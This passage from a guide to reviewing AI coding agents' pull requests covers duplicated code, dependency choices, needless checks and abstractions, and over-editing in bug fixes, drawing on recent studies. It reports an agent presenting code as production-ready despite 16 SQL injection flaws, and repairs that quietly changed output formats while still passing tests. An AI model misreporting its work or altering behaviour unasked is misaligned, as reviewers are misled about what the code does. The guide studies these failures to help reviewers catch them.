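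Ordinary line counts would not have shown this difference. Across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines on average (23.8 and 23.0), but people removed more (25.5, compared with 16.6 for agents).

The redundancy result comes from one repository, crewAI, because the comparison takes so much computing. crewAI had more agent pull requests than any other project in the data, so it may not be typical. A high score shows only that two functions are similar, and there may be a good reason for the similarity. The score also uses the closest match, so a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a high score than one that adds a single function. The comparison does suggest that agents in this project repeated more code, but it doesn't mean that 29 per cent of their code was redundant.

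### What reviewers and project histories show

Huang and colleagues also ran reviewers' comments through a program that classifies emotions. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers conclude that reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible, and so don't check whether it repeats existing code.

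That may happen, but the emotions in the comments don't show it. A reviewer can point out a duplicate in neutral language, and may see no reason to get angry with a program. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks. The comments also came from the wider set of projects, while the redundancy scores came only from crewAI, so the study didn't test whether the most redundant pull requests got the mildest reviews. Counting how often reviewers mentioned existing code would have been more direct.

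*Reviewing Beyond the Change* examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 per cent named something that already existed outside the change. One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." Not all of these comments asked for reuse, but in a checked sample, about two thirds told the contributor to look at, use, follow or update the thing they named. The program that searched the comments found only an estimated 59 per cent of such references, so the true share is probably higher. Some reviewers do catch existing code, but the study can't show how many duplicates nobody mentioned.

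Larger repositories had more of these comments, on both people's and agents' pull requests. Any contributor can find it hard to know what a big project already contains.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026 and found little change in the median share of duplicated lines. Between the first and last versions, it went from 6.4 to 6.35 per cent in the Java projects and from 3.35 to 3.55 per cent in the Python ones. By some measures, functions within the Java projects became less alike, while the Python projects showed no clear change. If agents' duplicates always survived review, we would expect them to build up in old projects like these.

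This is good news for maintainers of established projects, but it doesn't show that agents avoid duplicating code. All the 2026 versions had traces of agent activity, but the study didn't separate the agents' code from other code, and years of older code dilute whatever agents add. Similarity across a whole project is also a poor measure of individual clones. In a project with 2,000 functions, one new duplicate creates one close pair among almost two million pairs, which leaves the median where it was. RepoReuse and the crewAI study measured the new code itself, which is what a reviewer has to judge.

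### Searching for what the code does

If the function already exists, it probably has a different name from the one the agent chose, so it's better to start the search from a description of the behaviour, such as "takes a number and returns it with commas between the thousands". If that description would make sense in an unrelated program, someone has probably written the function before.

The search can then go from the widest source to the narrowest:

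1. The standard library, which comes with the language and needs no installation.
2. The dependencies, meaning outside packages, that the project already has installed. Their risks and updates are already part of the project, so calling one more of their functions adds little.
3. The repository itself.

For business rules, such as when an invoice counts as overdue, the reviewer should go straight to the repository, since no outside library will contain them.

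Inside the repository, a text search works best on things that any version of the function would need. In the shop, the reviewer could try:

```
git grep -n -F ':,}'       # code that formats numbers the same way
git grep -n -F '.total'    # code that uses the same data
git grep -n -i -E 'def .*(amount|price|money)'   # likely names
```

The search for `:,}` would find `format_amount` even if it had a different name. It would miss a Type 4 clone, which might build the text in a loop. To find one of those, the reviewer can ask which other part of the program must already have the same problem. Invoices show amounts too, so the reviewer can check how the invoice code prints them.

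A new agent session can do some of this searching if the reviewer gives it the description and asks for files and line numbers. On the first turn of RepoReuse, agents did not know the names of the library functions they needed. They read 83.6 per cent of these functions but called only 64.5 per cent of them. Agents seem better at finding existing code than at deciding to use it, and the reviewer can make that decision. The reviewer can check any match by opening the file, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code doesn't exist.

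Hand-written substitutes are probably more common in agents' pull requests than needless new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents. Agents added a library import in 29.5 per cent of them, but added a new dependency to the project in only 1.3 per cent. The new dependencies were often tools for testing or development. In TypeScript, agents imported outside packages in 38.1 per cent of pull requests and the standard library in 11.1 per cent, while in Go they preferred the standard library. Twist and Zhang note that there's no accepted figure for how often a good developer should import libraries or add dependencies, so these results don't prove that agents use libraries too little. They do suggest that a reviewer will more often need to check whether something the project already has would do the job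 than whether a new package is needed.

Once the search turns up a candidate, someone should run both versions on the same inputs, including awkward ones such as an empty input, a negative number and an accented letter. In the shop example, -500 would expose the bad clone. Two versions can both be right even when their outputs differ. In the header example, the two encoders give different outputs for `R&D!` and both are right, so the author had to know what the standard allows before choosing the shorter one.

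### When a small copy is better

Sometimes the search finds a suitable package that the project doesn't use yet. Cox (2019) argues in *Our Software Dependency Problem* that developers accept such packages too easily. Cox, who worked on dependency support for the Go language, describes adding a package as handing the work of writing, testing and maintaining code to someone you often don't know. To calculate the expected harm, multiply the severity of each possible problem by its probability and add the results.

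For a very small package, those risks can outweigh the work it saves. In 2016, left-pad's developer deleted the package, which contained one eight-line function, from the public collection of JavaScript packages. This broke builds for many users of Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript outside browsers. Many of them had never heard of left-pad, because their projects depended on it only through other packages. In 2018, someone added hidden code to another JavaScript package, event-stream, and the code stole bitcoin from users of a particular wallet.

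If a project needs only a tiny part of a package, Cox says it may be simplest to copy that part and keep the copyright notice. He quotes a proverb from Go programmers: "A little copying is better than a little dependency." The project's maintainers then have to fix any bugs in the copy themselves, because it won't automatically get later fixes to the original.

Ronacher (2025) says in *Build It Yourself* that having a model write a small function now takes less time than starting to look into a package. His example is a Rust package that finds the width and height of a terminal window. It has had 26 releases and brings in three or four other packages, while the version Ronacher wrote ten years earlier still works without any updates. He makes an exception for libraries that solve hard problems, such as graphics or the HTTP protocol.

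His argument is consistent with the header example, in which the library call was the improvement, because calling a library that the project already uses doesn't add a new supplier, as a new package would. A reviewer can therefore ask for existing functions wherever they fit and still be reluctant to approve a new dependency for ten lines of code.

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) used language models to help write 44 single-file Python modules that need only the standard library, most of them replacements for popular packages. They checked the replacements against the original packages on shared inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure. About two thirds ran at least half as fast as the originals, and some were much faster because they left out general-purpose code. A module that retries failed operations had 36 times less overhead than the package it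 replaced. Together the modules made 88 indirectly installed packages unnecessary.

How well replacement worked depended a good deal on the module's size and subject. Modules with a single narrow purpose, usually under 200 lines, needed one or two rounds with the model. For the largest, a developer had to work out the structure first. Replacements did badly where the original gets its speed from compiled code. Ding and Stevens's module for PNG images was 7 to 45 times slower than Pillow, the usual package, and they left out heavy numerical libraries altogether. Some replacements also lack the original's less common features, which becomes a problem if the project later needs one.

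Copying makes sense when the code is short, its job is unlikely to change, and a test can show that it works. In code that handles encryption, network protocols or input from strangers, a mistake can be harmful and hard to notice, so it's usually better to depend on a package that many people use and maintain. Before approving a package, Cox would look at its tests, its open bug reports, how long people have maintained it, and what other packages it brings in.

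Within a project, a copy can also be better than a shared function. Marchezan and colleagues show two almost identical pieces of code from doccano, a tool for labelling text, in its 2021 version. Both receive a list of items and delete them. These are the lines that differ:

```python
Label.objects.filter(pk__in=delete_ids).delete()                          # label.py
self.model.objects.filter(user=request.user, pk__in=delete_ids).delete()  # comment.py
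```

The line in `comment.py` deletes only items that belong to the person making the request. Marchezan and colleagues suggest the developers could have moved the common logic into one reusable part. But a shared function would need an option for whether ownership matters, and a caller that set it incorrectly could let one user delete another's comments. Each copy is four lines long, and keeping both is reasonable if the rules for labels and comments can change separately.

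By the same test, the shop should have only one `format_amount`, since any change to one version would have to be made in the other too, though that may not be a burden when agents do the updating. Percent-encoding is different because its rules are fixed, so a correct duplicate might not need to change for decades. The header function was worth replacing mainly because keeping it would have given people 15 more lines to read. When a reviewer accepts a copy, a short comment with its source will help the next person who finds a bug in either version.

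## Removing checks, options and layers that nothing needs

Once the reviewer has settled the design and looked for existing code, what remains is the new code itself, and the program may not need all of it. All of it is visible in the diff, which makes this check quicker than the previous two. The difficulty is that a needless check or layer usually looks like careful work. In the invented shop, the common forms might look like this:

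```python
if order.items is None: return                 # impossible state: every order has a list of items
price = prices.get(product, 0)                 # fallback: a missing price becomes 0
CURRENCY = os.getenv("SHOP_CURRENCY", "GBP")   # setting: the shop sells only in pounds
class InvoiceStore(ABC): ...                   # interface: only SqlInvoiceStore implements it
def get_total(order): return order.total       # wrapper: it only passes the request on
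def format_amount_v1(n): return str(n)         # dead code: nothing calls it
logger.info("Entering get_total")              # redundant logging: nobody will use this message
```

Fallbacks do the most harm, because they turn a failure into a plausible wrong answer. The post *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* gives the example of a function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if anything goes wrong. Its callers can't tell a real 0 from a lost connection. If the function queries a table that doesn't exist, testers may see a harmless-looking 0 and miss the mistake until it affects customers.

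Each on/off setting doubles the number of versions of the program that might behave differently. Five settings give 2⁵, or 32, versions, and the tests will probably cover only one or two. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a programming assistant, gives a milder example of an unneeded setting, a configuration entry for a constant that the program uses in only one place.

An interface is a list of functions that a class must provide, which lets the rest of the program use several classes interchangeably. If there is only one class, a reader has to look in two places to find out what runs. Tests sometimes supply a second class, such as a fake mail sender that records messages instead of sending them, and then the interface may already be useful.

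Programmers call structure added for imagined future cases "speculative generality". XP123's *Speculative Generality* traces the term to *Refactoring*, a 1999 book by Fowler and others.

### Asking what would fail without it

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines a label for overengineered patches, which covers new classes, options, wrappers and factories that the reference solution doesn't need. A reviewer has no reference solution, but can ask which current requirement would fail if a given part were deleted. The answer has to be something that someone asked for or an input that can occur now, so "We may want text messages later" isn't a reason to keep the part.

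In an invented example, the shop's owner asks for an email to every customer with an overdue invoice. Suppose the shop already has the short nightly job sketched earlier, which picks the overdue invoices, calls `send_reminder` for each and then fills in `reminded_on`. The agent only has to write `send_reminder`, and it returns this:

```python
class ReminderError(Exception):
    pass

class ReminderChannel(ABC):
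    @abstractmethod
    def send(self, invoice): ...

class EmailChannel(ReminderChannel):
    def send(self, invoice):
        if invoice is None or invoice.customer is None:
            return
        body = f"Invoice {invoice.number} is overdue: {format_amount(invoice.total)}"
        send_email(invoice.customer.email, "Payment reminder", body)

class ChannelFactory:
    def create(self, kind="email"):
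        if kind == "email":
            return EmailChannel()
        raise ReminderError(f"Unknown channel: {kind}")

class RetryPolicy:
    def __init__(self, attempts=3, delay=5):
        self.attempts, self.delay = attempts, delay
    def run(self, action):
        for attempt in range(self.attempts):
            try:
                return action()
            except Exception as error:
                logger.warning("Reminder failed: %s", error)
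                time.sleep(self.delay)
        raise ReminderError("Reminder not sent")

def send_reminder(invoice):
    channel = ChannelFactory().create("email")
    RetryPolicy().run(lambda: channel.send(invoice))
```

That is 30 lines, not counting blank ones. The reviewer goes through the parts:

| Part | Lines saved | Which requirement fails without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 5 | None, since every reminder goes by email |
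| Interface | 3 | None, since only one class implements it |
| Check for a missing invoice or customer | 2 | None, since the job passes real invoices and the database requires a customer for each |
| Retry policy | 11 | None, since the job tries again the next night |
| Custom exception | 2 | None, since only the factory and the retry policy raise it |
| Class around the email code, and the calls to it | 4 | None, since a plain function does the same |

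Three lines are left:

```python
def send_reminder(invoice):
    body = f"Invoice {invoice.number} is overdue: {format_amount(invoice.total)}"
    send_email(invoice.customer.email, "Payment reminder", body)
```

Two of the deleted parts could have done damage. If a customer were missing, the check would return without raising an error, and the job would fill in `reminded_on` as if the email had gone out. The retry policy catches every kind of error, so it would also run code with a misspelt variable name three times, pausing after each attempt.

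The retry policy needs a second look, though, because email does fail. Without it, a failed email stops the nightly job before it sets `reminded_on`, so that customer gets another chance the next night. But everyone later in the list misses out too, and if the address is permanently wrong, the job will stop at the same place every night. The owner asked for an email to every customer with an overdue invoice, so here a requirement does fail. The agent's version has the same fault, since it raises `ReminderError` after the third attempt and nothing catches it. The job needs a defence in the loop, where the program can move on to the next customer:

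```python
try:
    send_reminder(invoice)
except EmailError as error:        # one bad address must not stop the others
    logger.error("No reminder for invoice %s: %s", invoice.number, error)
else:
    invoice.reminded_on = today
```

`EmailError` stands for whatever error the shop's mail function raises when it can't send. The guard adds four lines to the job, so the new version has seven lines instead of 30 and handles a failure that the longer version didn't handle.

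### A castle where the project needed a house

In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), Jochen Lillich describes Greenhouse, a side project for which an agent wrote most of the code. After connecting the site to the streaming service Twitch, the agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. The proposal included a "durable subscription ownership record" and a "safe cleanup tombstone". Lillich didn't understand the proposal, but he assumed the agent did and approved it.

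The first attempt took hours, and a separate reviewing agent found too many flaws to save it. Lillich then told the agent to split the work into smaller pieces. The second attempt seemed to succeed, and it added a lot of new code and tests for every situation the site could conceivably meet. One code path handled the case where Twitch issues a token (a kind of temporary password) but the site fails to store it.

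Lillich asked for a critical review of whether the code's everyday usefulness justified the extra maintenance. He paraphrased the answer as "Heck no". When he asked what had gone wrong, the agent replied that its use of distributed-systems language had led it to add protections far beyond what Greenhouse needed. It already had the information that the site was not safety-critical.

The agent's verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lillich's question was leading and a model's explanation of its own earlier output may be plausible but wrong. The stored-token path still shows how the deletion question would have helped. If the site loses a token, the user can presumably reconnect the account, which is a small nuisance on a hobby site. Splitting the task had only made it easier to build the wrong thing, and Lillich concluded that he has to understand an agent's plan before it writes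 any code.

### Karpathy's assumptions

Whether a check is unnecessary depends on the program around it. In October 2025, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why coding models had been little help with nanochat, his project of about 8,000 lines for building a small version of ChatGPT. He called the models "way too over-defensive" and complained about "all these try-catch statements", which intercept errors so the program can keep running. He said the models kept trying to write production code, while his code relied on assumptions he was happy with.

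Someone who runs nanochat to learn from it is probably better off if a broken assumption stops the program with a clear error. A bank's payment service can't simply stop, so the same try-catch statement might be essential there. Karpathy also said the models misunderstood code that departed from common practice. They kept suggesting a standard component for coordinating several graphics processors, although he had written his own short routine to do this.

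His remarks concern the tools of autumn 2025. He mostly used autocomplete then, and didn't find the agents useful on balance for this project. In a February 2026 post that Willison quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". But he was still complaining about bloated abstractions in January.

### What studies of logging and class design found

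Logging is one of the few kinds of surplus code that researchers can count automatically. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 projects. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, which is some evidence that they don't scatter needless messages everywhere.

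Where both agents and people changed logging, agents made about 30 per cent more logging changes per thousand changed lines. But agents' pull requests were smaller, and small ones contain more logging per line whoever writes them. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups were almost level, at 1.64 and 1.59 changes per thousand lines. People made 72.5 per cent of the later changes to logging in agents' pull requests. This doesn't show that agents' logging needed more cleaning up, because people's own logging needed revision slightly more often (81.6 per cent of pull requests, against 77.2).

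An earlier experiment that Ouatiti and colleagues cite found that a GPT-4o model added too many log messages, often at the start or end of functions, but the model's task was to add logging. In ordinary agent work, a reviewer should look for missing messages as well as redundant ones.

The evidence on class design also goes against the complaint. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared Java versions of the board game Kalah written by three models with 150 written by postgraduate students on a software maintainability course. The models generally wrote fewer classes and less code than the students. Six concepts in the rules, such as the board and the player, could each have had a class. The students' programs typically had classes for four or five of them, and the models' programs for two or three.

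The researchers also varied the prompt. One version said nothing about object-oriented design, a second asked for a clear design, and a third gave detailed advice, such as small classes with one responsibility each. These are the typical (median) sizes of the programs, all of which passed the 19 tests:

| Model | No design advice | Broad advice | Detailed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 classes, 214 lines | 6 classes, 290 lines | 6 classes, 301 lines |
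| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 classes, 205 lines | 5 classes, 227 lines | 5 classes, 245 lines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 class, 108 lines | 2 classes, 132 lines | 4 classes, 159 lines |

A one-sentence request for a clear design made GPT-5.4's programs about a third longer, so some of the layers in a diff may be there because the developer asked for good design.

Zhang and colleagues call the small programs oversimplified because their few classes mix several responsibilities. That is a reasonable worry, but the researchers didn't test whether the small programs were harder to change. The students also had a reason to add classes, since their course was about maintainability. By YAGNI, a finished board game may need only one class of 108 lines. The models wrote each program from scratch, so the study can't show what agents add to an existing project.

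Other measurements are mixed or hard to interpret:

- *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) compared four older models with reference solutions. The models' code had more cases of excessive complexity (1.11 per solution against 0.65) but slightly less dead code, which here meant only unused imports. It also had about one unused abstraction per solution, while the reference code had none. A count so close to one may mean that the tool flagged each solution's main class, which nothing else in a short exercise calls.
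- Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 500,000 samples, in which the models' code was generally simpler than people's but more likely to contain unused code.
- *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that names introduced by agents, such as those of functions, disappeared after a median of 3 days, against 34 for people's. Developers may have been deleting surplus code, or simply working fast.
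- Huang and colleagues found little difference in complexity between agents' and people's changes. About 85 per cent of the changes had a complexity score of zero, so this measure could hardly have detected a needless wrapper.
- *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns* (2026), citing earlier work, says that models seldom apply design patterns correctly. Patterns are standard named structures, and the factory is one of them.

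None of these comparisons measures how many of the interfaces, factories and wrappers that agents add to real projects serve no purpose. There is little measured evidence that agents over-abstract, much less than there is for duplication, and the claim rests mainly on programmers' reports. A reviewer shouldn't assume that every new class from an agent is unnecessary.

### What an unneeded feature costs

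Fowler works out the cost of building too early with an insurance company that is adding storm risks to its pricing software. It expects to need piracy risks in six months, and supporting them would take two months. If the team builds that part now, the software for selling storm insurance arrives two months late, and the company loses two months of income from it. The extra code might then add a couple of weeks to the sales software, because programmers have to work around it. Which of his four costs a premature feature brings depends on how the guess turns out:

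| The feature turns out to be | Build | Delay | Carry | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never needed | yes | yes | yes | |
| needed, but built wrong | | yes | yes | yes |
| needed and built right | | yes | yes | |

"Carry" is how much the code for a planned feature slows other changes before the feature is needed. Fowler puts the odds that a planned feature is unnecessary at two in three or higher, because only a third of the features in a Microsoft study improved what they were meant to improve. The study covered features for users, so its figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often a factory or a setting is unnecessary.

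An agent that writes the piracy code in an afternoon removes most of the work of building it and much of the delay. One of Beck's reasons for waiting is that early structure spends money sooner and delays revenue, which is also a weaker argument when the structure takes minutes to write. His point about committing too early still holds, and the code remains a burden for as long as people have to read it.

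Fowler suggests imagining the change a team would have to make later if it left the feature out now. If the shop ever wants reminders by text message, someone can write a second function and an "if" to choose between the two. That will be no harder later than it is today, so the code doesn't need the factory yet. He admits that leaving something out is occasionally a serious mistake, but thinks such cases are rare and memorable. Data is a likely exception, because if the shop doesn't record when it sent each invoice, no later change to the code can recover the dates.

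### Where a program needs its defences

A trust boundary is a point where data enters from a source that the program doesn't control, such as a web form, an uploaded file or another company's service. The program should check data there, once, and the code behind the boundary can then rely on it:

```python
quantity = int(form["quantity"])            # a customer typed this
if not 1 <= quantity <= 100:
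    raise BadRequest("Quantity must be between 1 and 100")

line_total = quantity * price               # later code needs no second check
```

Agents leave out defences as well as adding needless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, classified 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported. Insecure code appeared in 41 of them. Architectural faults, including unwarranted abstraction, appeared in 25. These numbers don't show which problem is more common, because people rarely report a needless wrapper as a safety failure, but they do show that missing defences cause real trouble. In one case, an agent presented code as ready for production although it had 16 serious openings for SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them:

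```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")     # unsafe
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))    # safe
```

The safe version passes the address separately, so the database never treats it as a command. It takes no more code than the unsafe version, so a necessary defence doesn't have to make the code longer.

Guards also belong where a mistake could destroy data or move money, even if an earlier check should have prevented it. A second check before the program deletes a customer's account is far less trouble than a wrong deletion. If that check finds a problem, the program should stop with an error, because returning quietly would hide that the earlier check missed it.

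Programmers disagree about where to catch errors. *CatchAll* (2026), which presents a method for generating error handling, favours catching them where they occur, so that the program can continue or stop safely and the handling stays near the source of the error. The post on guardrailing tells agents to generally pass errors up to the caller. A criterion in *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is compatible with both. It requires code to handle expected failures at the correct layer and not swallow unexpected ones. The correct layer is the one that can do something useful about the failure. In the reminder example, that was the loop rather than `send_reminder`, because only the loop can move on to the next customer.

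### Callers, types and coverage

To find out whether a check can ever trigger, the reviewer can start with the function's callers. If a search for `send_reminder(` shows that every caller passes a real invoice, the function doesn't need to check for a missing one. This doesn't work for a published library, whose callers are in other people's programs. A search can also miss calls that a framework makes by name, so a function with no visible callers may still be in use.

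Types, which state what kind of value a function accepts or returns, can answer the question without a search:

```python
def send_reminder(invoice: Invoice): ...                # always an invoice: no check needed
def find_invoice(number: str) -> Invoice | None: ...    # may find nothing: its caller needs a check
```

Python doesn't enforce these notes while the program runs, so they help only if the project uses a type checker, a tool that compares them with the code. They are also weak evidence about data that has just arrived from outside the program. For stored data, the reviewer can look at the database's rules, such as one requiring every invoice to have a customer.

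Coverage, the record of which lines ran during the tests, can point to suspicious guards, as it did with the padding in the hand-written encoder. How much it helps depends on the project. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured which of the lines that agents added were never run by any test:

| Kind of line | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
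| Inside try-catch blocks | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| "If" statements | 62.5% | 13.3% |
| Assignments | 63.1% | 16.1% |

In the Java projects, an untested try-catch block stands out from the code around it, though this finding is based on only 43 lines. In the Python projects, tests missed most of the ordinary code too, so a reviewer can learn very little from an untested guard there.

Test coverage can make a necessary check look useless, or a useless one look necessary. A check for a full disk may be essential even if no test ever runs it. A useless check for a missing invoice will count as covered if the agent also wrote a test that calls the function with `None`. The reviewer can ask for a test that reaches the check through a real entry point, such as the web form or the nightly job. If nobody can write one, and the check protects neither money nor data, the reviewer can delete it. If doubt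 remains, the check can raise an error instead of returning a default, so that developers find out if the supposedly impossible case ever happens.

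## Keeping a bug fix as small as the bug

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a Python function with an off-by-one boundary error in one line. Correcting that line was enough to pass all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60, with new code to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample curves. Its version also passed all five tests. Other models received the same function, and among those whose five attempts all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

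Over-editing matters more in a bug fix than in a new program, because the surrounding code already works and people rely on it. The reviewer has to compare every changed line with what the program did before.

### Measuring an edit against a known repair

To measure over-editing, Zhu and colleagues needed bugs whose smallest repair they already knew. They took 400 working solutions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python problems with tests, and damaged each in one or two places, for example by changing `<` to `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept a damaged version only if it failed the tests. The known repair undoes the damage. In half the problems it changes a single token (a name, number or symbol), and it never touches more than two lines. The functions average about ten lines.

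The main measure is how much further the model's version is from the broken code than the known repair is:

```
distance = tokens inserted, deleted or replaced / tokens in the longer version

excess   = distance from broken code to model's repair
           − distance from broken code to known repair
```

Suppose a broken function has 40 tokens and one needs to change. The known repair is a distance of 1/40, or 0.025, from the broken function. The model returns a 60-token function that is 25 token edits from the broken one, a distance of 25/60, or 0.417. The excess is 0.417 − 0.025 = 0.392. A model that changed only the faulty token would have an excess of zero.

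The second measure is how much cognitive complexity a repair adds. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard code is to follow and rises with each branch or loop, especially a nested one. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests.

To check whether the excess matches what reviewers care about, three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair for ease of review, it had the lower excess in 94.8 per cent of cases. For faithfulness to the original, the figure was 96.9 per cent. But in a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, only 79 contained unnecessary edits, while 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. An unexpectedly large fix therefore deserves a closer look, but its size alone isn't a reason to reject it.

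### What one added clause changed

Zhu and colleagues compared two requests in 50 settings, which included many models with and without extended reasoning. The standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With this clause, excess fell in all 50 settings, and the average dropped from 0.195 to 0.131. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6 per cent, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

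In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 solved fewer checkpoints when the prompt asked for leaner code. Asking a model to preserve the original code is probably safer here, because that code was correct apart from the planted bug, so preserving it can't remove a check that the tests depend on.

The models differed widely, as these two show with high reasoning effort:

| Model | Excess, standard request | Excess, added clause | Pass rate, standard request | Pass rate, added clause |
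|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |

Even with the clause, GPT-5.5's excess was about twice that of Opus 4.7 without it. In SlopCodeBench, however, GPT-5.5 wrote less eroded programs than Opus 4.7. A team therefore can't assume that the model that writes the tidiest new code will also make the smallest repairs.

With the standard request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5 added more complexity when it reasoned. With the preservation clause, DeepSeek V3.2 made larger edits when it reasoned. Increasing model size did not reliably reduce the excess either. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-Coder generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

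The researchers also compared several wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The pass rates are too close to rank the wordings by correctness, since two percentage points is only eight problems. The three-line limit produced the smallest edits, but none of these bugs needed more than two changed lines. On a real bug that needs ten changed lines, the same limit could lead an agent to write a bad fix.

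### What the extra edits contained

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, from five models. A repair could belong to several categories:

| Pattern | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the whole task again |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed outputs or side effects |
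| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added extras such as plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or fixed data |

Contract drift is the most dangerous of these because other code may depend on the old behaviour. One of the broken functions wrote measurements of processor use to a file, with one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the function write all the records as a single JSON array, and the tests still passed. Any program that read the file line by line would have stopped working. The 34.7 per cent share for contract drift is a rough estimate, because five models that classified a sample agreed only moderately on this category.

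Models also over-edited easier bugs. When the mistake was in the boundaries of a slice (a section of a list), 87.4 per cent of repairs passed, but the average excess was 0.353. The researchers suggest that models treat one wrong index as a sign that the rest of the function is unsafe. That would explain the extra checks, but they didn't test this.

### Training a model to make smaller repairs

A prompt has to ask for small edits every time, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether training could make them a habit. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 4,141 damaged programs, then tested it on kinds of damage that it hadn't seen in training. They compared four methods:

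- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the known repairs.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning has the model write eight repairs for each program, then trains it on the three smallest that pass.
- Direct preference optimisation teaches it to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest.
- Reinforcement learning rewards small repairs that pass.

The reward combined the tests with the size of the edit:

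```
repair passes:  reward = 0.1 − excess
repair fails:   reward = −0.2
```

A passing repair with no excess scores 0.1, and a failed repair scores −0.2. The 60-token repair in the worked example passes but scores 0.1 − 0.392 = −0.292. Any passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one. The formula requires a known repair for comparison, which is easy to provide for planted bugs but harder for new ones.

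| Method | Pass rate on unfamiliar bugs | Excess | Score on general coding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Only reinforcement learning avoided a loss on the general problems, where the untrained model scored 32.6 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning has the best score for excess changes, but that score covers only the repairs that passed. The fine-tuned model fixed 93.2 per cent of the familiar kinds of bug, so it had mostly learned to undo particular kinds of damage.

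The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone. The excess was 0.189, compared with 0.050 for the full reward, and the pass rate was slightly lower (73.5 against 78.2 per cent). Cosine's results lacked this comparison. It is good evidence that a reward based only on tests leaves over-editing in place and that a penalty for size can remove most of it, at least for a small model and planted bugs.

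The model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a language this training did not include. The average repair shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 token edits, while the pass rate barely changed. But the model fixed only about 7 per cent of those bugs, so this result is based on few repairs.

### When extra edits break the fix

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs in working programs. It measures precision, the share of changed lines that the fix needed. If a model changes eight lines and only two of them needed to change, precision is 25 per cent. The benchmark gives some credit for a slightly longer fix if the extra lines are essential to that fix.

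On one-line bugs, none of nine models exceeded 72 per cent precision, even though they were prompted to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had pass rates of about 76 per cent, but their precision was 39.7 and 71.8 per cent respectively. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84.3 against 75.8 per cent) but was less precise (60.9 against 77.8 per cent). Opus 4.7 made more targeted repairs than GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks, but the model that fixed more bugs was different on each.

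Letting models run the tests and try again didn't make their edits smaller. They passed more often, but their precision generally stayed the same or fell. With access to the tests and error messages, Claude Code reached only about 50 per cent precision.

The researchers also read a sample of 240 imperfect patches. Among those that failed the tests despite some correct edits, 39.2 per cent had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. Over-editing can therefore make a repair fail as well as make it harder to review. Wider edits occasionally helped. Among patches that fixed all the planted bugs and passed but changed too much, 1.9 per cent had also repaired a real bug left unfixed in the reference solution.

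### Recent agents in whole repositories

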